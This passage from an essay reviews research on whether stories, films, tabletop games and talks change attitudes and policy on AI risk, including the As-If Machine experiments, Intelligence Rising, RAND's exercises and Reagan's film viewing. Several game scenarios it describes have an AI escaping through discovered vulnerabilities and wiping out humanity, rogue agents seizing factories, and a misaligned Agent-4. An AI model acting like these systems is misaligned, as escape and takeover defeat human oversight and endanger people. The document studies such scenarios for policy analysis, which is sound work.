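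They have weaker evidence that absorption works by suppressing counter-arguments. When they asked students to list their thoughts about the murder, they got reactions such as "Horrifying", which they could not classify as for or against anything. In another experiment, with 69 people, the more absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the story. That fits the theory, but noticing false notes might also make readers less absorbed. Cause and effect are similarly unclear in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a 2004 study in which Green found that the more absorbed of 152 undergraduates also thought a story more realistic. A writer can't tell from these results whether to work on the suspense or the plausibility.

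Other researchers have since run many experiments on stories and persuasion. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined a number of them in a 2016 meta-analysis and reported that narratives affect beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This is evidence that stories can persuade, but because the result is an average over many kinds of story, it is little help in predicting the effect of a particular film about AI.

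Green and Brock's definition of a narrative requires characters, an unresolved problem and an identifiable beginning, middle and end, so it excludes some of the works that campaigners make. *Writing Doom* easily meets the definition. *AI 2027* has a plot but gives more space to companies and numbered AI systems than to people. A magazine cover has no plot unless the viewer supplies one, so the research on transportation may not apply to it.

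Works that show a quiet, ordinary future may also absorb people less than works that show a catastrophe, even if they represent the likely future better. Green and Brock rewrote the murder story so that the little girl gets the giggles at a clown blowing bubbles, and kept much of the imagery and the length. On a scale from 15 to 105, average absorption among 38 students was 62 for this version and 74 for the murder. If that difference holds more widely, a catalogue of dead batteries and bad firmware would be at a disadvantage.

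Many readers may not remember whether a story was labelled as fact or fiction. In the first experiment, Green and Brock printed the label in bold at the top of the first page, but 32 of the 95 students whose answers they analysed gave the wrong label afterwards or said they didn't know it.

### Two experiments with the As-If Machine

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a risk feels closer when people write a story about the event happening to them. Their software first asks participants about their lives and routines. One AI agent uses the answers to write an opening in which the event affects that person, and two others work out the consequences and a plot. The participant continues the story, and whenever they pause, a fourth agent suggests the next few words. Participants accepted about one suggestion in six.

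The team used AI as a writing tool, but neither experiment was about the risks of AI. The team preregistered both, recording its hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

The first experiment, in April 2026, was about science funding and had 1,007 American participants. One group spent six minutes co-writing a story in which they had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. The third used the same software as the first group to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

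In August the team ran the second experiment, on satellite security, with 894 people. The first group co-wrote a story about a cyberattack that disrupted their day by cutting off services such as navigation and card payments. The second group read a NATO workshop's scenario about the everyday effects of such an attack, and the third again wrote about a celebrity or coloured sounds. The NATO scenario is the closest thing in either experiment to a campaigner's warning, because it is a fixed, fictional account of a disaster that has not happened.

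Afterwards, participants rated how relevant the issue felt and how easily they could imagine its effects on them, which gave a score for psychological closeness. They also answered questions about policy. Co-writing made both issues feel closer than reading did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The gains in policy attitudes differed much more, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

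A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.54 standard deviations would put the average reader of the NATO scenario above about 70% of the comparison group, while a gain of 0.16 would put the average reader of the cancer story above only 56%. Compared with unrelated writing, co-writing raised closeness by 0.80 for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. Attitudes rose by 0.67 for satellites but by only 0.10 for science funding, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

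Part of the gap between the topics may come from the questions, because the two attitude scores don't measure quite the same thing. For science funding, the team asked only how much American science had benefited the participant and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. Answers to those two questions shifted so little that for satellites the team switched to seven sliders on the importance of the issue, spending priorities and willingness to oppose cuts.

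### How much the fixed scenario achieved

For most makers of fiction about superintelligence, the important comparison is between the people who read the NATO scenario and those who wrote about something unrelated. Subtracting one of the published contrasts from the other gives an estimate:

closeness: 0.896 − 0.379 ≈ 0.52 standard deviations

attitudes: 0.666 − 0.544 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

A calculation from the group sizes and spread of answers in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study gives a 95% range of roughly −0.04 to 0.28 for the scenario's effect on attitudes. The scenario made an attack on satellites feel much closer, but it may not have changed what people wanted done about it, since the range includes zero.

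The answers to a single question show the same pattern. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to say whether they would vote against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security. The average answer was 58 after unrelated writing, 62 after the NATO scenario and 72 after co-writing.

A more gripping scenario might have done better, since NATO's was written for a workshop and each experiment included only one fixed text. But if the result is typical, a film or a scenario with dated events could make its audience feel that superintelligence matters to them without making them much keener to regulate it. Works in which the audience takes part may have an advantage, but Ashkinaze and colleagues can't say why, because they tested the personal details, the ready-made opening and the act of writing together. A campaigner who copied only the personal details might not get the same effect.

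They also warn that the software could make a manufactured risk feel personally relevant, regardless of accuracy. If people come to feel that superintelligence is close after writing about it, that is evidence of how the exercise affected them, not of how close superintelligence is.

### From closeness to support for policy

People who feel close to an issue tend to support action on it. Among those who did not co-write a story about the issue, each additional standard deviation of closeness was associated with 0.44 more support for science funding and 0.57 more for satellite security. This correlation alone does not show that a campaign that increases closeness would increase support at the same rate.

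The table checks this assumption by multiplying the gain in closeness from each story by the rate for its topic, then comparing the result with the actual change in attitudes. All figures are in standard deviations, relative to unrelated writing. The middle column and both fixed-story rows are calculated from the published results.

| Story | Gain in closeness | Gain in support that this would predict | Actual gain in support |
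|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer story (science funding) | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Co-written story (science funding) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| NATO scenario (satellites) | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Co-written story (satellites) | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

In three of the four cases, support rose by less than half the predicted amount or not at all. One likely reason is that some people already cared about satellites or science. They would report high closeness and strong support whatever they had just read, which would make the two look more tightly linked than they are.

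Ashkinaze and colleagues' own analysis gives more support to closeness as an explanation. Their statistical model attributes 0.24 of the 0.54 gain over the NATO scenario to it. But they acknowledge that the model can't establish that one caused the other, because they measured closeness and attitudes at the same time and did not randomise closeness. They also note that earlier attempts to reduce psychological distance had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour.

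The experiments also cast some doubt on the order of the chain. Co-writing a story absorbed people more than reading a fixed one only to the extent that it made the issue feel closer. When the team combined both experiments in one model, hardly any of the change in attitudes came through absorption alone. But the team had built the model with closeness first and absorption second, the reverse of the usual account, and data collected at a single moment can't show which order is right. Still, campaigners might do better to connect the risk with their audience's lives than to make the plot more exciting.

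### Settled opinions and unbelievable details

Participants who knew least about a topic changed most. Co-writing raised support for science funding by 0.32 more than the cancer story did among participants unfamiliar with the topic, but no more than the story did among the rest. For satellites, co-writing's gain over the NATO scenario was 0.68 among unfamiliar participants and 0.47 among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

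Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer opinions about science funding than about space cybersecurity. Over two years, American national news outlets published 493 stories that mentioned science funding and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in attitudes to science funding (3.9%) than in attitudes to space cybersecurity (0.7%), though it explained little in either case.

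AI is in the news far more than satellite security, so by this reasoning a story about superintelligence will change fewer minds now than it would have when hardly anyone had heard of the subject. People may still have no settled view on narrower questions, such as whether governments should limit the computing power companies use to train AI. The audience matters too. The team paid its participants, whereas people who choose to watch a half-hour video about AI risk probably know something about it already.

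In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme in participants' comments on both what had worked in the story and what had not. Some said it made the cuts feel real, while others thought it was absurd for a serious illness. This complicates Finn's case for speculative specificity, since each detail that helps readers picture a story also gives them a reason to doubt it. In the second experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes still moved more in that experiment than in the first, so such doubts did not stop the stories from working. However, most readers will find losing control of a superintelligence harder to believe than losing their card payments.

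Other participants became so caught up in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. About one in eight substantive complaints in the first experiment were of this kind. In the second, a similar complaint was that the story never explained how better security could have prevented the attack. A story about someone who loses their job to an AI system could likewise leave readers worrying about their careers without thinking about who should control the system.

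### "Killer robots" and science-fiction fans

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, call them "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested whether science fiction has this effect. They summarised the results on the site Good Authority in response to a *New York Times* article in which Finn argued that stories about killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI.

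Young and Carpenter gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. When people explained in their own words why they opposed the weapons, only a few mentioned science fiction.

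The result counts against the idea that campaigners can create opposition with a frightening phrase. It is much weaker evidence about films, because nobody in the experiment watched one. Most Americans have known about the Terminator for decades, so any effect it had on them would already have been present in both halves of the sample. The experiment therefore doesn't support Young and Carpenter's suggestion that popular culture may have no measurable effect on most people's attitudes.

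They did find that people who had seen a lot of science-fiction films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and even more so if they were asked about films first. Fans may differ from other people in many ways, so the first result does not show that the films changed their minds. The second is more informative because the order of the questions was part of the experiment, but it concerns only a small group.

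In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to support uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Viewers who felt more immersed in science fiction were also more in favour of changing other planets, but not of uploading minds. People who followed science news closely were more supportive of both ideas. These are correlations too, and people who like the idea of living on Mars may watch more films about it. But they fit Kirby's observation that even a frightening film such as *The Lawnmower Man* can win support for the technology it shows. A campaigner's film about superintelligence might similarly make some viewers want it to be built.

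### A film that explained more than it persuaded

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

Students who saw the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do for elderly people, by one point on a five-point scale. About 16 days later the difference was almost as large. But they were not significantly more willing to use a robot themselves or to let one look after a relative. The estimated gain in willingness was 0.16 points, and with so few students the true effect could have been anything from a moderate loss to a substantial gain.

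Appel and colleagues emphasise the film's indirect effect on students' willingness to use the robots. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots suited their own principles, and students who felt this way were more willing to use them. This account has the same weakness as the As-If Machine model, because the experimenters assigned only the film and not the later steps. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea can put people off, which might have offset some of the gain. A film about superintelligence could similarly explain the danger successfully and still leave viewers divided over what to do about it.

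Their paper describes two other experiments relevant to science fiction. In one, Markus Appel and Martina Mara gave people either a short story about a robot or a leaflet about the same robot, and those who read the story found the robot less eerie. In the other, Rapp and colleagues put information in either everyday or fantastic stories and then gave readers a general-knowledge quiz. Readers drew on both kinds of story for their answers, but less on the fantastic ones. If superintelligence strikes readers as fantasy, they may keep what they read about it separate from their beliefs about the world. This is a reason to set such stories among familiar offices and products, as Bleecker's studio does, even if the result is less exciting.

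### Dystopias and radical action

A story can also change attitudes that its writer did not intend to change. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found consistent evidence that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. They found no evidence for the more familiar worry that such stories reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it.

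A campaign group that publishes a dystopia about AI companies presumably wants readers to write to their representatives, but this evidence suggests that some may also become more willing to excuse violence. The experiments did not test whether readers would commit violence, which is a much bigger step. Popular dystopias also tend to have a cruel government and a hero who fights it, and readers may be responding to that. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody rebels, because people are prosperous and contented until the end. A separate experiment would be needed to find out whether a story like that has the same effect. It should ask readers about radical action as well as support for regulation, so that it can detect this unintended effect.

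### A talk about extinction

A survey at a book event gives a rough idea of how a non-fiction warning about superintelligence can affect people's views. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the argument in 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

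Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continue largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The headline result is the median, which moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band and makes the change look larger than it was. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

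Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of being in a room with a speaker who plainly hoped for a high number. They acknowledge that attendees may have felt some social pressure, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less inclined to answer the second. The two men who reported the results were also the speaker and the moderator.

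The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, half of them put the risk at about 50% or more, while the median answer to a similar question in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Very few people who dismiss the idea will spend an evening hearing about it.

As in the As-If Machine experiments, newcomers changed their views most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could raise more of the objections themselves, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. With only ten experts, this is a guess. But campaigners who write for newcomers can expect readers' agreement to depend partly on their not having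 heard the objections.

The survey can't show whether a story would have worked better than the talk, since nobody at the event read one in its place.

### What a direct test would need

Researchers could use existing methods to test the effect of a work such as the 80,000 Hours film of *AI 2027*, randomly assigning people to watch the film, read a plain summary of the same argument or watch something unrelated. Without the summary, they couldn't tell whether viewers had responded to the story or just to the information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have already run experiments with narratives about existential risk from AI, but they tested whether these narratives distract people from present harms.

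Afterwards, the researchers would need to ask separately about each step: whether people understood how misalignment could arise, how close the risk felt, how likely they thought it was, and which policies they supported. They should also ask whether viewers now believed details the writers had made up, such as the name of the next president. A second survey some weeks later would show which changes lasted. In a review of research on transportation, Green and Appel (2024) describe people as changed "at least temporarily" by a story. A change that fades within days is of very little use to a campaigner who hopes to influence an election or a legislative vote.

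A laboratory study would also overstate the film's effect, because participants who are paid to watch usually reach the end, while the average YouTube viewer left the *AI 2027* film after ten minutes.

The experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group (2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.12²) to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on attitudes as small as the estimate for the NATO scenario, 0.12 standard deviations. With three groups, that comes to about 3,300 participants, more than three times as many as in either of the As-If Machine experiments. A smaller trial could easily miss the effect, and the film's critics and makers might then take the result as proof that the film had no effect.

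## Exercises in which policymakers act out a scenario

Players in a tabletop exercise usually spend two to five hours on a scenario and must decide how to respond to the events in it. The exercise reaches far fewer people than a popular film, but the organisers can choose who takes part, and a dozen well-placed officials may matter more to a campaigner than a very large number of strangers.

### How an exercise works

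Organisers stop a scenario at a point where somebody has to make a choice. They give each player or team a role, such as the American president, the Chinese government or the head of an AI company. Some players may also receive private information. For example, the head of the company might learn that a safety test has gone badly and have to decide whether to tell the president. Someone who only reads the scenario knows about the test from the start and can easily think the right decision is obvious.

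The exercise then proceeds in turns, each covering part of the story. Players talk, bargain and commit to actions, and a facilitator decides the consequences using fixed rules, dice or personal judgement. The next turn starts from the resulting situation. In a debrief, players explain what they were trying to achieve and discuss what they would now do differently.

These exercises have two main formats. In a competitive game, each team's moves change what the others can do, and the story may end in a way the organisers did not expect. In a committee exercise, the players are all on one team and discuss a crisis that the organisers wrote beforehand. The committee format produces fewer surprises, but organisers can repeat it with different people and compare their answers.

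### A game of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a competitive game about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do almost any task better, faster and more cheaply than a person. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams usually play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. There is a three-hour version, but Ross Gruetzemacher, a professor at Wichita State University who helped create the game, told Axios that shortening it "just doesn't work". He and his colleagues also find the online version less instructive than playing in person.

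In August 2025, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported on a game in Paris. Gruetzemacher moderated, and the 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Each turn, the teams divided limited resources between making AI more capable and making it safer, and a "technology tree" set out which advances became possible.

In the game's version of 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, more likely. After an hour of play, two nuclear powers were close to a confrontation. Successful research then put human-level AI within reach by 2027, but no team had spent anything on safety that turn. The moderator told the players that an AI catastrophe was now only a matter of time, unless war came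 first, and that they might have a chance if they worked together. They distrusted one another and kept racing. In 2027 one team deployed a powerful system without being sure it was safe. The system improved itself, escaped through software vulnerabilities it discovered, and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

The players made only some of this story. The table separates their decisions from what the moderator and the rules added.

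| Players' decision | What the moderator or the rules added |
|---|---|
| The American team blocks chip exports | An invasion of Taiwan becomes more likely |
| The teams invest in capabilities and neglect safety | Research succeeds, and human-level AI comes within reach by 2027 |
| One team deploys a system that may be unsafe | The system escapes and kills everyone |

The left-hand column is evidence about how people behave, though it comes from only 12 of them. They heard an explicit warning and still preferred speed. But they were playing a game, in which recklessness has no real consequences and makes for a better story afterwards, so real ministers might be more careful. The right-hand column shows only what the organisers believe. As TIME points out, the researchers behind the game think that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and they have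 built both assumptions into the rules. The same three decisions might have led to a product recall if the rules had made most unsafe systems fail early and embarrassingly.

The game's creators admit that it is a flawed tool for prediction. Gruetzemacher hopes that players leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The Paris game may well have given players that sense, but they would have got it from the rules even if the rules were wrong.

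### Patterns across many games

The result of one session could easily be a fluke, but the organisers have run the game many times. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an earlier version after 30 events. That version was designed to find critical decision points and gaps in research, educate players, and promote shared visions of beneficial AI.

The three senior facilitators have since reviewed 43 games that they ran after a redesign. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement asked them what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the game had changed their views. They reported that races between teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was very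 important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

Forty-three games is a lot for an exercise of this length, but they are not independent evidence that racing is dangerous, because the same small group wrote and applied the rules that make it dangerous. The finding about agreements is more informative. Players have to want an agreement and negotiate one, so the fact that agreements appeared in game after game is some evidence of how people respond to this kind of pressure. The evidence would be stronger if observers had counted the agreements and recorded how each one failed. Instead, the findings depend mostly on what three people noticed and remembered.

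The AI Futures Project can vary the starting point of its exercises, which also gave it ideas for *AI 2027*. One version begins with an American government that is far more worried about AI, and more competent, than anyone expects the real one to be, and that leads an international agreement to pause. In another game, a single AI system had nearly half the world's computing power and was far ahead of all the others for a time. Later in that game, the public also had access to the most advanced systems, but this hardly affected the outcome.

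One player in that game thought afterwards that China could have been bolder, and wanted to play again to see whether China could win by pressing for an early deal. This is a sensible suggestion, because one game can establish little. When one person plays a whole country, that person's caution can look like national strategy. Organisers would need to repeat the game from the same starting point with many different players to tell the two apart.

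### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In exercises run by RAND, an American policy research organisation, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each exercise lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 participants and requires no preparation. According to RAND's Rich Girven, his team held 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

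RAND chooses scenarios that are both an acute crisis for the United States and a "signpost" on the way to a world transformed by AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers the scenario closest to loss of control, which was run four times starting in spring 2025.

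In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players discuss the options their staff have prepared and recommend a response. The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons. RAND's team wrote this development in advance, so the players' first-turn decisions can't prevent it. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their earlier decisions.

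Smith and colleagues list 50 participants across the four runs. Only 17 were current or former government officials, including seven principals, who had served at the top level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official among its 12 members.

Notetakers recorded what the players argued about and which capabilities and plans they wished the government had ready. The players' response depended above all on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while working closely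 with it, so players wanted investigators to be able to identify an attacker much faster.

Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. When they tried to shut down vulnerable machines, they didn't know which ones to choose or whether the government could do it. Private companies own most of these systems, and many of the robots may be imported. In the second turn, players wanted somebody to analyse the AI system's motives so that they could communicate with it.

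Players understandably wanted to know who the attacker was, because the organisers had left this out of the first briefing. The conflict between the responses is a more useful finding, because an official who has planned only for a Chinese attack could make a loss of control worse by cutting off the one country whose help is essential. The wish list of capabilities also calls for some caution, because RAND's analysts included needs they thought a discussion implied, as well as those players stated, and made small changes to the scenario between runs.

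RAND has written up other scenarios in the same way. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance, more counterintelligence and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

### Exercises inside governments

Governments have also used the method. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, playing each side's moves against the other's. The details are classified, and Sullivan will not reveal how the exercises ended. He says he grew more worried about AI while in office, but he doesn't attribute this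 to the exercises.

In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. The participants came from government, universities and business, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. These cases show that senior people thought the method worth a day or more of officials' time, but they don't show what effects it had.

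### Who takes part and what organisers measure

Smith and colleagues explain in unusual detail how they recruited their players. They began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, people the first invitees recommended, and policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. This is a good way to collect informed ideas, but officials who think AGI is hype will rarely give up an afternoon to play, so the players probably take the premise more seriously than their colleagues. Many of those who are worried after the exercise may have been worried before it, like the audience at Soares's talk at Harvard.

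RAND's notes and the Intelligence Rising facilitators' memories record what people did during the exercises. They cannot show whether players' views changed, how long any change lasted or whether an official later wrote a plan at work. The As-If Machine experiments give some reason for optimism, since people who helped to write a story changed their attitudes more than people who read one. However, those participants wrote about disruption to their own daily lives, while tabletop players pretend to be somebody else.

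An exercise may also persuade participants more than it should. If stories persuade partly by feeling like experience, as Green and Brock suggested, several hours of bargaining and betrayal may persuade even more. An official who has watched a simulated arms race end in extinction may remember the outcome long after forgetting that a rule of the exercise produced it.

Organisers could find out more with little extra effort by asking every player the same questions about risk and policy before the exercise, straight afterwards and three months later. In the last survey, they could also ask what the player had done about the risk since the exercise. A waiting list would make the test stronger. Organisers would randomly assign half the officials on the list to play in spring and half in autumn, then compare the two groups in summer. With a dozen players at a time, this would take many sessions,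 but RAND already runs enough.

### Design workshops for policy

The exercises above begin with a crisis, but designers who work with policymakers more often begin with an ordinary scene and ask what people would want to change about it. Voss and colleagues did this with coloured cards in workshops on ageing for the British government. One card was a prompt for participants' gut feelings.

The cards helped participants express opinions that an open discussion might have missed. A younger participant thought a fully serviced tower block looked like a prison, while a retired participant thought it would be a nice place to downsize to. For transport, the team drew the same future under public and private governance, so that people could compare ways of running a city rather than the technology. Facilitators still had to steer the conversation away from current parking prices. Voss and colleagues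 recommend using the technique alongside forecasting to test public reactions in a form that policymakers can use.

Nobody tried to get around the policies these participants asked for. A more recent method, Design-Policy Adversarial Futuring, adds opponents. *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour, three-step workshop on automated vehicles.

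First, each group draws two cards, one for the vehicle's job and one for its relationship with a human, and writes a short story about them. One group drew "law enforcement car" and "betrayer", and invented Joey, a 64-year-old police officer who takes bribes. Joey delays his patrol car's software updates to hide his misconduct, until the car updates itself and tries to enforce the law on him. Second, the group draws a card with a policy concern, such as privacy or control, and picks one thing that could go wrong. Third, half the group become designers and half become policymakers, who get another set of cards with levers such as regulations, bans and taxes. Each side proposes a remedy and then tries to defeat the other's.

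Joey's policymakers proposed that every police car should have a human operator who had passed a test and was responsible for the car's updates. The designers complied by adding a hand scanner, which would confirm that the operator was the person who had passed the test, but not that he had stayed honest since. The policymakers then began to consider vetting officers throughout their careers. The policymakers challenged the designers just as effectively. When the designers wanted all police cars to check one another over a network, the policymakers made a stable connection compulsory, which could put cars out of service in rural areas.

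Yu and colleagues conclude that remedies tended to move harm elsewhere rather than remove it. This may well be true of real regulation, but the workshop is weak evidence for it because the organisers had told each side to make the other's proposal cause harm. All 12 participants were researchers who study how people interact with automated vehicles, and none was there as a policymaker. The workshop shows that the method can find a loophole in a proposal within two hours, but not whether officials would accept the talking cars.

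### Scenario scrutiny

A policy writer can run a similar test without players. The writer takes a proposal and tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each point who would act differently because of it. The AI Futures Project calls this scenario scrutiny, and introduced it while planning a scenario with recommendations for the American government. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) claims that many proposals for handling AGI fail this test, and that writers can improve a proposal by finding where it fails.

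Laws on AI liability are a good example. The idea is that a company that has to pay for the damage its systems cause will spend money to prevent it. To illustrate the method, the table applies such a law to the plot of *AI 2027*.

| Point in the story | What the law would change |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: OpenBrain has a system that is good at hacking | If OpenBrain sells the system, victims of hacking could sue, so it has a reason to add safeguards |
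| February 2027: Chinese spies steal Agent-2 | OpenBrain might have invested more in security, but only if the law covers harm done with a stolen model |
| March to August 2027: OpenBrain uses Agent-3 for its own research | Very little, because nobody outside the company has suffered any harm to sue over |
| September 2027: researchers find signs of misalignment in Agent-4 | Too little, because the possible harm is far greater than OpenBrain could pay |
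| Mid-2030, in the race ending: almost everyone dies | Nothing, because there is no court left |

Some invented figures show the problem in September 2027. Suppose that Agent-4 has a 1% chance of causing damage worth $100 trillion, and that OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is

0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

but OpenBrain can't pay out more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most

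0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

If going back to Agent-3 would lose the company $50 billion in business, its managers save it money by keeping Agent-4, even though the expected damage to everyone else is 20 times that amount.

The writer can now revise the law to apply before any harm occurs, for example by fining a company that ignores a failed safety test or by requiring it to insure against disasters. This would give OpenBrain's safety team a much stronger position in September. The writer then has to run the revised law through the scenario again. By August the White House is planning for an arms race, and it could exempt OpenBrain. A proposal that works only if a powerful government acts against what it sees as its interests may still be useful, because governments sometimes do, but the writer should explain why this one would. Readers wanted much the same explanation for Plan A, the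 AI Futures Project's own recommendations.

In scenario scrutiny, whoever picks the scenario also has a lot of influence over the result. The liability law does badly in *AI 2027* because the dangerous systems stay inside one company and the first serious harm is also the last. If AI developed slowly, and its failures were frequent, public and small enough to pay for, the law might work well without revision. A fair test would use several scenarios, including some by writers who expect slow progress. If the law broke down at the same point in most of them, that would be a much stronger argument against it than its failure in *AI 2027*.

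## How fiction has reached lawmakers and what followed

People who claim that a work influenced policy may mean any of four things, and the more ambitious claims need much better evidence. If a president signs an order after watching a film, for example, the film may not be the reason, because his staff may have started drafting the order before he saw it. The table lists the four claims, the records that would support them and the cases that come closest.

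| Claim | Record that would support it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| An official saw the work | A diary, a viewing log or the official's own word | Reagan and *The Day After*; Biden and *Mission: Impossible*; United Nations delegates and *Slaughterbots*; Vance and *AI 2027* |
| An official cited it | A transcript or report in which the official uses the work to make a point | The House of Representatives and *WarGames*; Krishnamoorthi and *The Matrix* |
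| An official changed a stated view | Different statements before and after, with no other likely cause in between | None clearly; *The Day After* is the best candidate |
| An official made a decision that would otherwise have gone differently | Drafts or memos that show what the official would have done without the work | None clearly; Reagan and *WarGames* is the best candidate |

Film-makers and campaigners like to tell stories about their influence, while officials may be embarrassed to admit that a film swayed them. A work may therefore have had an effect even if no record shows it. But a diary entry or transcript from the time deserves more weight than a recollection, because people who remember both a film and a policy can easily come to believe that one led to the other.

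### Reagan and The Day After

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Reagan had already seen it at Camp David on 10 October, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He didn't know whether it would help the "anti-nukes", but he concluded that the United States had to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

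Reagan wrote this on the day he watched the film, so it is excellent evidence of how he felt but much weaker evidence that he changed his mind. He had said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he had always defended deterrence. He also did not change the most important nuclear decision of that autumn, and new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany three days after the broadcast, as planned.

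The political scientist Beth Fischer makes the best case for a larger effect in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). She argues that Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union softened between October 1983 and January 1984, when he gave a conciliatory speech, and she counts the film among the causes. But during the same months the Pentagon briefed him on its plan for nuclear war, and a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some officials in Moscow. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the events in the briefing resembled those in the film. The film may have helped him picture what the generals were describing, but the briefing would have been grim even if he had never seen it.

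A better-known but much less reliable story is that after Reagan signed a missile treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987, he sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in it. Meyer later called the telegram a myth.

### WarGames and the computer-security directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager uses his home computer to dial into a military system and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot a few days later at a White House meeting with advisers and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan had thought.

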